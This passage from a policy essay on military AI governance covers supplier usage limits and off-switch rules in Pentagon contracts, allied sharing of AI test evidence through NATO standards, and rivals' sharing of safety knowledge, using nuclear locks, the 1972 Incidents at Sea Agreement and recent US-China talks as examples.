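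OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because its model runs only in the cloud and its safety systems stay in place. This is a real advantage. The munition from the earlier sections has no radio link, so it could not use a cloud model, and OpenAI could notice some kinds of misuse that Anthropic could not see. But a cloud model could still choose targets for a drone that stays connected, and the safety systems help only if they are allowed to block something.

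Documents released in September raise doubts about that last condition. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's AI with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly say the pages containing this request were drafts. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but many are heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check most of what the companies have announced about their terms.

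### No supplier with an off switch

On 5 June Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, extended the Pentagon's position to future contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes two provisions that affect suppliers:

- Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.
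- Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it.

An agency can end a contract "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken it, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. Termination for default is much worse for the supplier, which may have to pay for a replacement and will find it harder to win other work.

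The second provision is reasonable for a tool that troops rely on in combat. It refers to the capability to interfere, so a supplier's promise not to use an off switch would not be enough. The obvious way to comply is to give the government its own copy of the model and let it decide when to install updates. But the supplier then could not repair the model quickly. If OpenAI discovered that its model misread a common map symbol, the fix would have to wait for the government's approval, unless the contract made an exception for urgent safety repairs.

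The provision is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's terms. A filter that blocks an analyst's request "prevents use" in the ordinary sense, and a cloud service works only while somebody keeps it running. The government could interpret the rule narrowly, or it could ask OpenAI to give up the controls that supposedly make its limits enforceable.

Competition further weakens suppliers' limits, because the Pentagon can take a request that one company refuses to another. A usage policy then works as a norm only if the main suppliers share it, and Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But Michael was right when he told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. A single supplier can go bankrupt or fall behind as well as object to a mission.

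The appeals court's ruling gives suppliers less reason to start writing limits on use into their contracts. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Henderson wrote in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label as Anthropic. A supplier worried about its model's reliability might now put the warning in a technical manual, where it would not look like a restriction.

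### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that contracts should allow every lawful use and leave the supplier no means of interfering. It gives three reasons: elected leaders and the law decide how the country may use force, a company has no such mandate, and a supplier that controls a tool could withdraw it in the middle of an operation and get soldiers killed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, emphasizes the third reason and argues that the California court underestimated the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

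The third step is persuasive about off switches and case-by-case permission. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. No commander could plan around such a call. But a fixed limit agreed in advance takes nothing away during a battle. Armies buy vehicles with weight limits and plan accordingly. The Pentagon could also have bought a different model for the two prohibited uses, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

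The companies argue that developers know how their models fail, and that current models fail too often for some uses in which a mistake could kill or wrongly accuse people. They say the law still permits some of these uses because it has not caught up with what AI can do, and that developers should be able to exclude them until it does.

Developers know their models well but know much less about the military task, especially when they cannot see how the military uses the model. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and a prohibition could outlast the fault that justified it. The claim about the law supports a new law better than it supports a company's veto, because deciding what the law should permit is a legislature's job.

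Neither argument deals well with a use that is lawful but that the model is known to perform badly. Suppose the Army puts a commercial model into the munition that searches for armoured vehicles. In this invented example, the model misidentifies 1 target in 1,000 in open desert, 1 in 50 over farmland and 1 in 10 over snow-covered villages. An attack on the villages would probably be unlawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would already exclude it, if someone had tested the model there. Farmland is a harder case, because a commander might lawfully accept an error rate of 1 in 50 to destroy an important target. The government's rule would then leave civilians' safety to the Pentagon's testers and approving officials.

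Anthropic's rule would stop both the attack over farmland and the one in the desert, where the model might make fewer mistakes than a tired human gunner.

Surveillance is different because greater reliability would not settle the objections to it. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location data on 10 million innocent Americans and uses a model to flag suspicious travel. If the model wrongly flags 1 person in 1,000, it will put 10,000 innocent people under suspicion. A better model would flag fewer of them but make it easier to track everyone else. Unreliability is therefore a good reason to delay this use, but not to prohibit it permanently. The lasting objection is about privacy and power, and only Congress can settle it for every supplier.

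A narrower clause could work better for the munition than either side's rule. The supplier would have to disclose known failures and the conditions in which it had tested the model. Any use outside those conditions would require new tests and a named official's signature. The government would still decide how to use the munition, and nobody would have an off switch, but an officer who sent it over farmland could not claim not to know about the 1 in 50 failure rate. The clause would do little about surveillance, because there the model may work exactly as described.

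### What an importing country can demand

Most countries will buy or license their military AI instead of building it. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, warns that a state may believe it is acquiring a capability "when, in fact, it is importing dependency". Her brief for the NPSGLOBAL Foundation lists five questions to answer before signing. The right-hand column shows what a buyer of foreign targeting software might ask for in response.

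| Question | Possible demand |
|---|---|
| Who controls updates and remote access? | A local copy, with no changes unless the buyer approves them |
| Which foreign laws and orders bind the supplier? | Prompt notice of any order that could affect the service |
| Can the state audit, test and explain the system? | Test results, logs and the right to run its own trials |
| What happens after an incident? | Deadlines for reporting, a named investigator and the buyer's right to suspend use |
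| Can the state leave without losing a vital function? | Data in a usable format and continued service during a transition |

The buyer needs to make these demands early. In an essay for SIPRI, Netta Goussac points out that procurement often settles the design choices that determine whether an army can use a system responsibly. Legal reviews and independent tests should also take place during procurement. A ready-made product is faster to buy but gives the buyer less control over its design and testing. A country without its own military rules can borrow from civilian ones, such as the IEEE standard for procuring AI.

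Even a good contract cannot remove the risk in the second question, because a supplier has to obey its own government. The wording of Hegseth's ban, for example, covered any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the American military, so a European arms maker that sold parts to the Pentagon would apparently have had to stop using Claude, even in products for its own country's army. The California court found the ban unlawful, but only after months of litigation that a foreign buyer could hardly have influenced.

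Bargaining power is the other obstacle. The Pentagon could offer hundreds of millions of dollars and choose among several leading American suppliers, and it still needed more than six months to replace Claude. A small country may have to accept standard terms. Argüello suggests an international package of model clauses and supplier checklists, open to all states. Ministries would not each have to draft their own clauses, and suppliers would find it harder to refuse audit rights to several small buyers than to one. A country could also run a model whose weights anyone can download. No supplier could switch it off, but the country would have to do its own testing and repairs.

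Supplier contracts can also spread norms to other countries without diplomacy. An army that accepts a usage policy prohibiting autonomous warfare takes on a stricter limit than any in the REAIM texts, even if its government never endorsed any of them. An "any lawful use" clause is much less effective at this, because what it permits depends on whose law applies. The same clause would permit more in a country with no law against mass surveillance than in one whose courts enforce a right to privacy.

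## Sharing standards between allies

A country that fields an ally's AI system needs to know how well the AI works and in what conditions. The ally can supply anything from a list of definitions to a copy of the model. The most useful material for judging safety is usually also the most revealing, which helps explain why allies have publicly agreed on principles but not on whose test results to accept.

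### Six things an ally can share

The table runs from the least to the most revealing.

| What the giver shares | What the receiver gains | What the giver reveals | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both sides mean the same thing by "error" or "autonomous" | Almost nothing | Definitions fixed in national policy |
| Process requirements | Knowledge of which checks the giver makes and who signs | How its approval system works | Classification of detailed guidance |
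| Test methods | The ability to run the same tests and compare results | Which conditions and enemy tricks worry it | Classification, export control |
| Test results | A reason to skip or shorten some tests | How often the system fails, and where | Classification, export control, suppliers' trade secrets |
| Test data | The ability to check the results and test other models | The quality of its sensors and the places and people it has filmed | The same rules, plus data protection |
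| The model | The ability to test it on home terrain | A copy that someone could search for weaknesses | Export control, trade secrets, sometimes classification |

The order is approximate. One result showing that a drone cannot recognise tanks under netting may be more sensitive than a thousand photographs of a training range.

Even a shared vocabulary would help allies avoid misreading each other's error rates, because one may count errors per image and another per attack. *Trust by Design* (Marijan, 2025) proposes a joint glossary of AI terms and common measures of reliability, which would prevent such mistakes without revealing much secret information.

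Classification restricts who may read a document, and an ally that receives a secret usually needs the sender's consent to pass it on. NATO partly solves this by giving each standard the lowest classification possible and moving the secret parts into a supplement. A common test for target recognition could therefore have open instructions for counting errors and a secret supplement listing the decoys that testers should try.

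The rules for intelligence are less orderly. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports a speech by Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official. Lynch said the 32 allies share even commercially produced intelligence through exceptions and workarounds. If AI has processed the material, he said, they must also ask whose model was used, what data it was trained on and what confidence threshold it applied. He wants one common model for NATO. That would make results easier to compare, but a fault in the model would affect every ally at once.

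**Export controls** can apply to information that is not secret. American arms rules cover technical data needed to operate or test a weapon, so a company that sends an ally a detailed test report may need government approval. The ally generally needs American consent before passing the report to a third country. Since September 2024, approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States have been able to exchange many controlled items without individual licences, though listed technologies are still excluded.

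**Data protection** matters when test footage shows identifiable people or number plates. European privacy law allows exemptions for defence, but CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024) argues that a government must show that each one is necessary and proportionate. An army could not rely on a blanket exemption to send an ally all its drone footage of a town.

**Trade secrets** can prevent a government from sharing a system it has paid for. If the contract gives the supplier control over the model and its test reports, the government needs the supplier's permission to share them.

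### What existing partnerships have exchanged

The Pentagon set up the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 as a forum with 12 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Israel and several European states. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined later. The forum's public statements describe talks about ethical principles, data and preparing armed forces for AI, but mention no agreement between members to accept one another's test results.

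AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone much further with fewer members. In a trial in southern England in April 2023, the three countries flew a mixed swarm of drones that detected and tracked military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. Later that year, a trial in Australia exposed robotic vehicles to electronic and laser attack. The three governments also announced plans to run common algorithms on their submarine-hunting aircraft to process data from one another's sonar buoys.

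The first trial showed that one country's model can run on another's drone, but the official announcement gave no error rates. Running an ally's model in a trial is not the same as approving it for combat. Retraining the model in flight makes approval harder, because the model that lands differs from the one testers examined before take-off.

NATO has been more cautious about sharing data. Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, lists a shortage of good data among the alliance's main difficulties and describes a pilot project for sharing it. The pilot covers public and unclassified information, and a possible maritime version would combine ship-tracking signals, satellite images and sonar readings. Starting with such data avoids most of the legal obstacles but leaves out much of what a targeting model needs, such as pictures of enemy vehicles taken by military sensors.

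### How NATO makes a standard

NATO had 1,203 standards in force in May 2018, on subjects from ammunition to terminology. The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) sets out the procedure for making and maintaining them. Norway, for example, could use this procedure to propose that all allies report tests of target-recognition models in the same form, with errors broken down by vehicle and terrain.

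1. Norway submits a proposal that explains the need and its urgency. NATO's leaders can also order a standard themselves, and the committees then cannot reject it.
2. The other allies reply whether they see the same need and can spare people for the work. If they do, the responsible committee assigns a working group and decides which ratifications the standard will require.
3. The group looks for a civilian or national standard to adopt, then for a NATO standard to modify, then for a civilian body to write one with. It writes a new standard only if all of these fail.
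4. Each ally works out what the draft would cost and change, then gives one of six answers. It can ratify and implement now or later, in either case with or without reservations, or it can decline to ratify or to take part.
5. If the answers meet the committee's criteria and nobody has objected, the allies have ten working days to raise a last objection. If none does, NATO issues the standard.
6. Each ally writes the standard into its own specifications, contracts and training, and reports its progress.

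A NATO standard for testing military AI would be either a standardization agreement (STANAG), which ratifying allies undertake to implement, or a recommendation (STANREC), which is not binding. NATO uses STANAGs for standards that help forces operate together and STANRECs for other useful practices. Norway would want a STANAG, and could argue that allies cannot safely use each other's targeting software without comparable test reports. An ally that saw testing as a national matter would prefer a STANREC.

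Even a STANAG, or standardization agreement, is a weaker commitment than its name suggests. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes the whole system as basically voluntary. Britain could ratify Norway's standard with a reservation that it will not report results by terrain, and so withhold the figures that an ally with different terrain would need most. The other allies could look up the reservation, because NATO keeps each country's ratification data in a central database.

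The committee does not have to wait for every ally to ratify a standard. Cristofari and Schmaglowski (2018), in *NATO Standardization Documents Development Process*, advise against using a simple majority by default and suggest considering which allies contribute most to the capability in question. For AI, those allies would usually include the United States. A reporting standard that 20 European allies had ratified would still be useful, but not for the many systems they buy from American companies.

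NATO's procedure is slow for software that may change every month. NATO reviews a standard every five years, and any major change needs a new round of ratification. An urgent standard can take a faster route, with its first review after two years. Norway would therefore do better to standardise the report format and how errors are counted, which could stay the same for years, than to name particular models or decoys in the standard.

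### Principles without a certificate

NATO has so far agreed on broad principles for AI. In its 2021 strategy, it committed itself and its members to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that these resemble the Pentagon's five principles of 2020. But NATO also planned to verify that members' systems follow its principles.

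The reliability principle is the most useful for sharing tests. It requires each application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested within them throughout its life. If one ally has tested a model only in the desert, another that wants to use it in forests has a new use case and cannot rely on the old tests alone. The principle allows certification through either NATO or national procedures, so it does not oblige any ally to accept another's certification.

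NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 but released only a summary at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). In the summary, NATO plans an alliance-wide AI testing network that uses test centres affiliated with its innovation agency, DIANA. NATO also admits that it needs to better understand which skilled testers and certification bodies exist. DIANA had announced a network of 182 test centres in 28 countries a few months earlier, so the harder problem may be finding out which of them can test military AI well.

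NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, reports that a range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing campaign in March. The page doesn't mention whether other allies will accept the results.

The certification standard has made less visible progress. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each ally nominates one expert, began developing it on 7 February 2023. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave a deadline of the end of that year. Almost three years after the deadline, NATO's timeline still lists the start of the work but not its completion. The board may have finished a version for internal use, but a company that wanted to certify its product would have no published standard to follow.

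The certificate would also show less than its name implies. NATO describes it as a process standard, so, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it would not cover the product. NATO's own bodies would have to comply, but member states could choose whether to use the board's tools. Persi Paoli and Afina recommend certifying safety and reliability directly, as existing military specifications do for software and cybersecurity. That would give buyers more information, but the certificate would need to name the version and conditions it covered.

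### A desert model in a forest

Suppose State A has tested a target-recognition model for drones in the desert, and its ally State B wants to use it in forests. The numbers that follow are invented.

| State A's evidence | Does it apply in the forest? | What State B must do | What State A must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone cannot attack without an operator's confirmation | Yes, on the same software and hardware | Repeat a few trials | Exact version, hardware and test procedure |
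| The software resists digital attacks | Mostly | Test the connections to its own networks | Which attacks it tried |
| The model rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks | No | Run new trials under trees and in each season | Raw counts by vehicle, distance and light, and how it chose the scenes |
| Operators catch most of the model's errors | Partly | Test its own operators with forest images | Their training, time per decision and share of errors caught |
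| Camouflage and decoys rarely fool the model | No | Try branches, netting and local decoys | Which tricks worked |

State B can accept much of the evidence about the lock because trees do not affect it. It can accept less of the evidence about recognition, because branches hide parts of a vehicle, shadows break up its outline, and the drone may have to fly lower and look from another angle.

A single precision figure could also mislead State B, because precision depends on the mix of vehicles (see the section on testing). State A tested the model in the desert on 1,000 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The model found 900 of the tanks and mislabelled 10 of the civilian vehicles as tanks, so State A could truthfully report a precision of 99%.

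State B's forest roads have 50 civilian vehicles for every tank. Even if the model worked equally well there, its precision would be only 64%. State B can calculate this only if State A discloses the separate counts.

State B then has to find out whether the model works equally well in forest. It could start by testing the model on 200 different civilian vehicles in forest scenes. If the model's true error rate were still 1%, it would mislabel six or more of them less than 2% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, it would do so about 94% of the time. A fairly small trial would therefore probably reveal a large drop in performance. That drop would matter because, at a 5% error rate, nearly three in four of the vehicles labelled as tanks would be civilian.

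Smaller differences take much larger trials to detect. State B would need about 4,000 vehicles to have a 90% chance of telling a rate of 1.5% from 1%. State A could save State B some effort by disclosing whether the training data included any forest images. If there were none, State B might retrain the model before running a large trial, since it would have to test the retrained version anyway.

State A could run State B's images through the model and return only the answers, instead of handing over everything. State B would then have to reveal the images and trust State A to run the test honestly. State A could avoid both problems by lending State B a sealed computer with the model inside, but State B could learn a lot about the model's weaknesses by trying thousands of images. A test centre that both countries trust could hold the model and the images and give each side only the results.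 NATO's planned network would be well suited to this.

### When one ally can accept another's tests

Allies already accept each other's checks on ordinary equipment. Under a NATO agreement on quality assurance, a government inspector in the supplier's country can check a factory's work on behalf of the buyer's government. Britain, France, Germany and the United States have also written common test procedures so that they do not have to repeat one another's trials. This works well for a property like a truck's braking distance, because engineers anywhere can measure it the same way and the truck does not change between the test and the sale.

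Two allies could accept AI tests on similar terms if they agreed on how to count errors and which software version and conditions each result covers. In the forest example, State B could formally recognise State A's tests of the lock and still run its own recognition trials. Agreements on particular kinds of test would be easier to reach than a general promise to accept each other's approvals. Britain, for example, could sign an agreement on one kind of test and keep its rule that a British officer must be satisfied with foreign AI.

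Allies could also recognise a testing laboratory rather than individual test results. Its inspectors would show that they can choose independent scenes, keep test images away from developers and report failures honestly. Each new model would still need testing, but any recognised laboratory could test it for all the allies. If ten allies each contributed 500 scenes from their own terrain, they would have 5,000 between them, including desert, forest and snow, a range that few of them could collect alone.

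### Has American policy widened the gap?

In 2026, the Pentagon made speed its priority and President Trump withdrew the previous administration's safeguards for AI in national security. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that the United States has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. It adds that European governments had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would comply with the shared principles. They can no longer assume this, and the brief concludes that Europe must be able to use advanced military AI without American help.

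The written requirements have changed less than this suggests. The United States has not withdrawn from NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", wording vague enough to fit both the old American policy and the new one. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also still appears to apply. The United States has not abandoned testing either. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a virtual proving ground, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*, and Trump's 2026 memorandum orders standard test methods. If the Pentagon publishes those methods, allies could adopt them.

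European governments also want speed, and in 2025 all the allies endorsed a plan to adopt new technology within 24 months at most. The plan includes help for governments to "accept risk". NATO's review board must also avoid creating unnecessary barriers to rapid adoption. Some of the divergence is unrelated to US policy. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that NATO and the European Union could drift apart on military AI, because NATO puts interoperability first while the EU emphasises technological sovereignty.

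The gap has probably widened more in the evidence behind approvals than in the rules for granting them. Allies that buy American weapons rely partly on American tests. The Pentagon has cut most of the civilian posts in its operational testing office and removed the office's annual reports from public view. Allies may still receive good test reports in private. If they don't, they will have to repeat more of the testing themselves, even where their principles match America's word for word.

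## Sharing safety knowledge between rivals

Allies exchange safety evidence because they may one day use each other's systems. A country shares safety knowledge with a rival to keep an accident or a false alarm from starting a war. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning that American nuclear missiles had been launched. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, though he was not certain that it was one. Better Soviet satellites would have reduced the danger to Americans that night.

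But better satellites would also have made the Soviet nuclear force more effective. Much safety knowledge likewise makes weapons both safer and more effective. A drone that stops mistaking buses for armoured vehicles kills fewer civilians and wastes fewer warheads.

### When helping a rival pays

A government can put both effects into one inequality. Sharing pays when:

fall in accident risk × loss from an accident > rise in the rival's effectiveness × cost of each point of that rise

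The harm on the right has to include the chance of war, because a better enemy weapon does harm only if the enemy uses it.

The table applies the inequality to two kinds of knowledge. A launch-authorisation lock stops anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code from the country's leaders. Robustness training teaches a targeting model to cope with bad weather, camouflage and unfamiliar terrain. The numbers are invented, and losses are counted as deaths in the country that shares the knowledge.

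| | Launch lock | Robustness training |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly accident risk | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 | From 2% to 1% |
| Deaths from an accident | 10 million | 10,000 |
| **Expected lives saved per year** | **800** | **100** |
| Rise in the rival's effectiveness | 0.1 points | 15 points |
| Expected deaths per year for each point | 100 | 10 |
| **Expected lives lost per year** | **10** | **150** |

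The lock doesn't improve the rival's aim, but it might let the rival keep slightly more weapons ready to fire, which accounts for the 0.1 points. Each point would add 100,000 deaths to a nuclear war, which has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, so it adds 100 expected deaths a year. The robustness training halves the chance that a drone's mistake starts a clash, but it also raises the drone's hit rate in poor conditions from 60% to 75%. Each of those 15 points would add 500 deaths to a war with a yearly chance of 2%, so it adds 10 expected deaths a year.

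Sharing the lock passes by a factor of 80, so it would still pass if the estimates were badly wrong. Sharing the training fails only narrowly. If the yearly chance of war were 1% instead of 2%, the expected loss would fall to 75 lives and sharing the training would pass. Well-informed officials could easily disagree about the chance of war by more than that.

The government could also share only part of what it knows. Suppose many of the dangerous mistakes happen when a drone strays from its patrol area, and software that sends it home would remove 60% of the risk that the full training removes. Sharing that software would save 60 lives a year, but it would also lead to 10 deaths a year if it raised the rival's effectiveness by one point. Looking for a part that doesn't help the rival aim is probably more productive than arguing about the whole package.

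The inequality leaves out some things that matter in practice:

- The rival may take more risks with a safer weapon. If a lock halves the risk from each weapon but the rival then keeps three times as many ready to fire, the total risk rises by half.
- Explaining a safety device may reveal how the sharing country's own weapons work, which adds a cost on the right-hand side.
- Civilians in other countries also benefit when a targeting model makes fewer mistakes, so a government that cares about them has more reason to share.

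Fear of helping an enemy also holds back agreements to limit military AI. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) describes governments worried that even accepting a definition of autonomous weapons could restrict their forces on the battlefield. The Dutch defence minister saw such limits as a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing safety knowledge is not always one, because when the inequality holds, a country gains by sharing even if its rival gives nothing in return.

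### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best historical test is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops were guarding some of them.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks on its nuclear weapons too. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs with Moscow, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which presents this as a leading country unilaterally sharing technology out of self-interest. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, also described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. The early locks were fairly simple, so the general principle could be very useful to Soviet engineers. The disclosure also helped by showing Moscow that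 a rogue American officer was less likely to start a war.

Later attempts to share nuclear safety technology went less smoothly, except with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together for years on guarding nuclear material and transporting warheads safely. The United States paid for much of the equipment. Both sides could improve the fences, containers and record-keeping around a warhead without revealing what was inside it.

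China asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining modern American locks would reveal too much about American warheads. The two countries' laboratories began to cooperate on protecting nuclear material, but stopped in the late 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Pakistan was an American partner rather than a rival, but neither country trusted the other with its nuclear secrets. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's arsenal, with helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. It did not provide permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because American officials concluded that the law barred them from doing so. Pakistanis also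 suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch".

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares these cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that political will is not enough and that much depends on how complex the technology is. A country can share a simple safety device by describing the general idea, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain from experience and cannot fully write down. Engineers have to work with their foreign counterparts to pass on that skill, which gives each side more chances to learn the other's secrets. Complex transfers therefore tend to succeed only where scientists have already built enough trust to work together closely.

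This fits the cases fairly well. The Soviet Union needed only an idea in the 1960s. By the 1990s, American locks were built much more deeply into the warhead, so sharing them would have revealed more. Russian and American scientists had the sustained contact that complex work requires, while the Chinese exchanges ended before such contact could develop.

Four cases cannot settle the matter, however. Russia in the 1990s was poor, needed American money and was barely a rival, which might explain the success there without any theory about tacit knowledge. Legal objections partly explain the failure in Pakistan. It is also hard to know how much the Soviet Union gained from the American disclosure, since its leaders had strong reasons of their own to keep officers from launching weapons without permission.

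Ding's argument still implies that a country that wants to help a rival should look for safety knowledge that fits into a short document. It can also reveal less by reacting to the other side's plans rather than presenting its own. American scientists used this approach, which they called "negative guidance", with France in the 1970s. They listened to French engineers describe their nuclear designs and indicated when the engineers were on the wrong track.

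### A rule of conduct at sea

Rivals can also reduce accidents without sharing any technology. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and sometimes collided. Aircraft flew low over the other side's ships, and crews aimed guns at them. Any of these encounters could have led to shooting.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two governments signed in May 1972, set rules for such encounters:

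- Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Crews must not shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge.
- Ships must signal their intentions when manoeuvring close to each other.
- Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of activities that endanger shipping or aircraft.
- Naval officers must exchange information about collisions and meet every year to review the agreement.

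None of these rules required either navy to explain how a gun, radar or missile worked, and a captain could see at once whether the other side was complying. In terms of the inequality, the rules reduced accident risk while barely changing the enemy's effectiveness, so even navies that expected to fight each other could easily agree to them.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in a 1985 study. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts broke down. But the agreement could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters.

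### Where AI differs

A PAL is a separate part of a weapon, whereas much of a trained model's safety comes from the same training that makes it effective. If American engineers showed Chinese ones how to stop a model from mistaking a snow-covered bus for a tank, the Chinese model would probably also get better at finding real tanks under snow. Methods that protect a model against a freak reflection may also protect it against a deliberate decoy. This overlap is why robustness training did so much worse in the table than the PAL.

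Some AI safety measures resemble a lock because they can work without improving the model's ability to recognise targets. Examples include geographic limits, timers and devices that require an operator's confirmation. Good examples could fit into a short document, in line with Ding's argument. But rivals probably know most of them already, so sharing them would bring little benefit as well as little harm.

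Governments also control less of the relevant knowledge than they did with nuclear weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, reports that commercial laboratories are often willing to publish their safety research, including methods for evaluating models. China can read this work without any agreement, but it has no such access to knowledge of how American military systems fail in realistic conditions, which the Pentagon has most reason to protect. The proceedings also note that states are reluctant to join security agreements that require too much transparency about their capabilities.

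A permissive action link (PAL), a device that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, could remain useful for years after its engineers had explained it to a rival. But a fix for one AI targeting model may not work on its replacement, which could arrive within months. Teaching a rival how to test its models well would therefore help it for longer than telling it about a particular fault.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a closer comparison, but it is harder to tell what caused an uncrewed vessel's movements. In 1972, a captain who saw a gun turning towards the ship could assume that a person had decided to turn it. If an uncrewed boat turns sharply towards an American destroyer, the destroyer's captain cannot tell whether an operator ordered the turn, the software made a mistake or the software did what its designers intended. Marijan describes a similar danger, in which a classification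 error sends a drone out of its zone and the other side could mistake this for the start of an attack.

### American and Chinese talks, official and unofficial

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. In November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

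The statement covers only the decision to fire. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the quoted words. Either country could use AI to detect missile launches or recommend a response and still comply, as long as a person decided whether to fire. AI could therefore still raise a false alarm like the one in 1983, and a president might have only minutes to question it.

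Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and security since 2019. The nonprofit NTI has helped organise a similar dialogue on nuclear security since 2018, and kept it going when official channels were closed. Participants in these meetings can discuss a proposal without committing their governments to it, but they usually can't disclose secret test results or change military policy.

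Official talks resumed under President Donald Trump. The sequence in 2026 was quick:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May | At a summit in Beijing, the two governments agree to a new round of talks on AI safety |
| 20 September | American officials propose a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security |
| Late September | During Xi's visit to Washington, both sides agree to a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
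| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the talks will cover how to assess advanced models and keep them under human oversight |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree on human involvement in military decisions |

The American and Chinese descriptions of the September agreement are almost identical, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. Yet Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI incident channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel was still a plan when Bessent spoke in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

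The Shenzhen agreement is even vaguer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. The first is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The broader version might require a person to take part in each choice of target. Under the narrower one, the munition from the earlier sections could attack every armoured vehicle in a 10-kilometre square on its own, because a commander launched it and one munition is hardly a major operation. The narrower version would still rule out a system that starts a war, or retaliates on a large scale, without human approval. That limit is worth having, but both armed forces probably observe it already.

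China does not appear to have published matching wording. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the agreement in writing.

Both governments kept competing throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft as another obstacle, though the experts it cites see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management.

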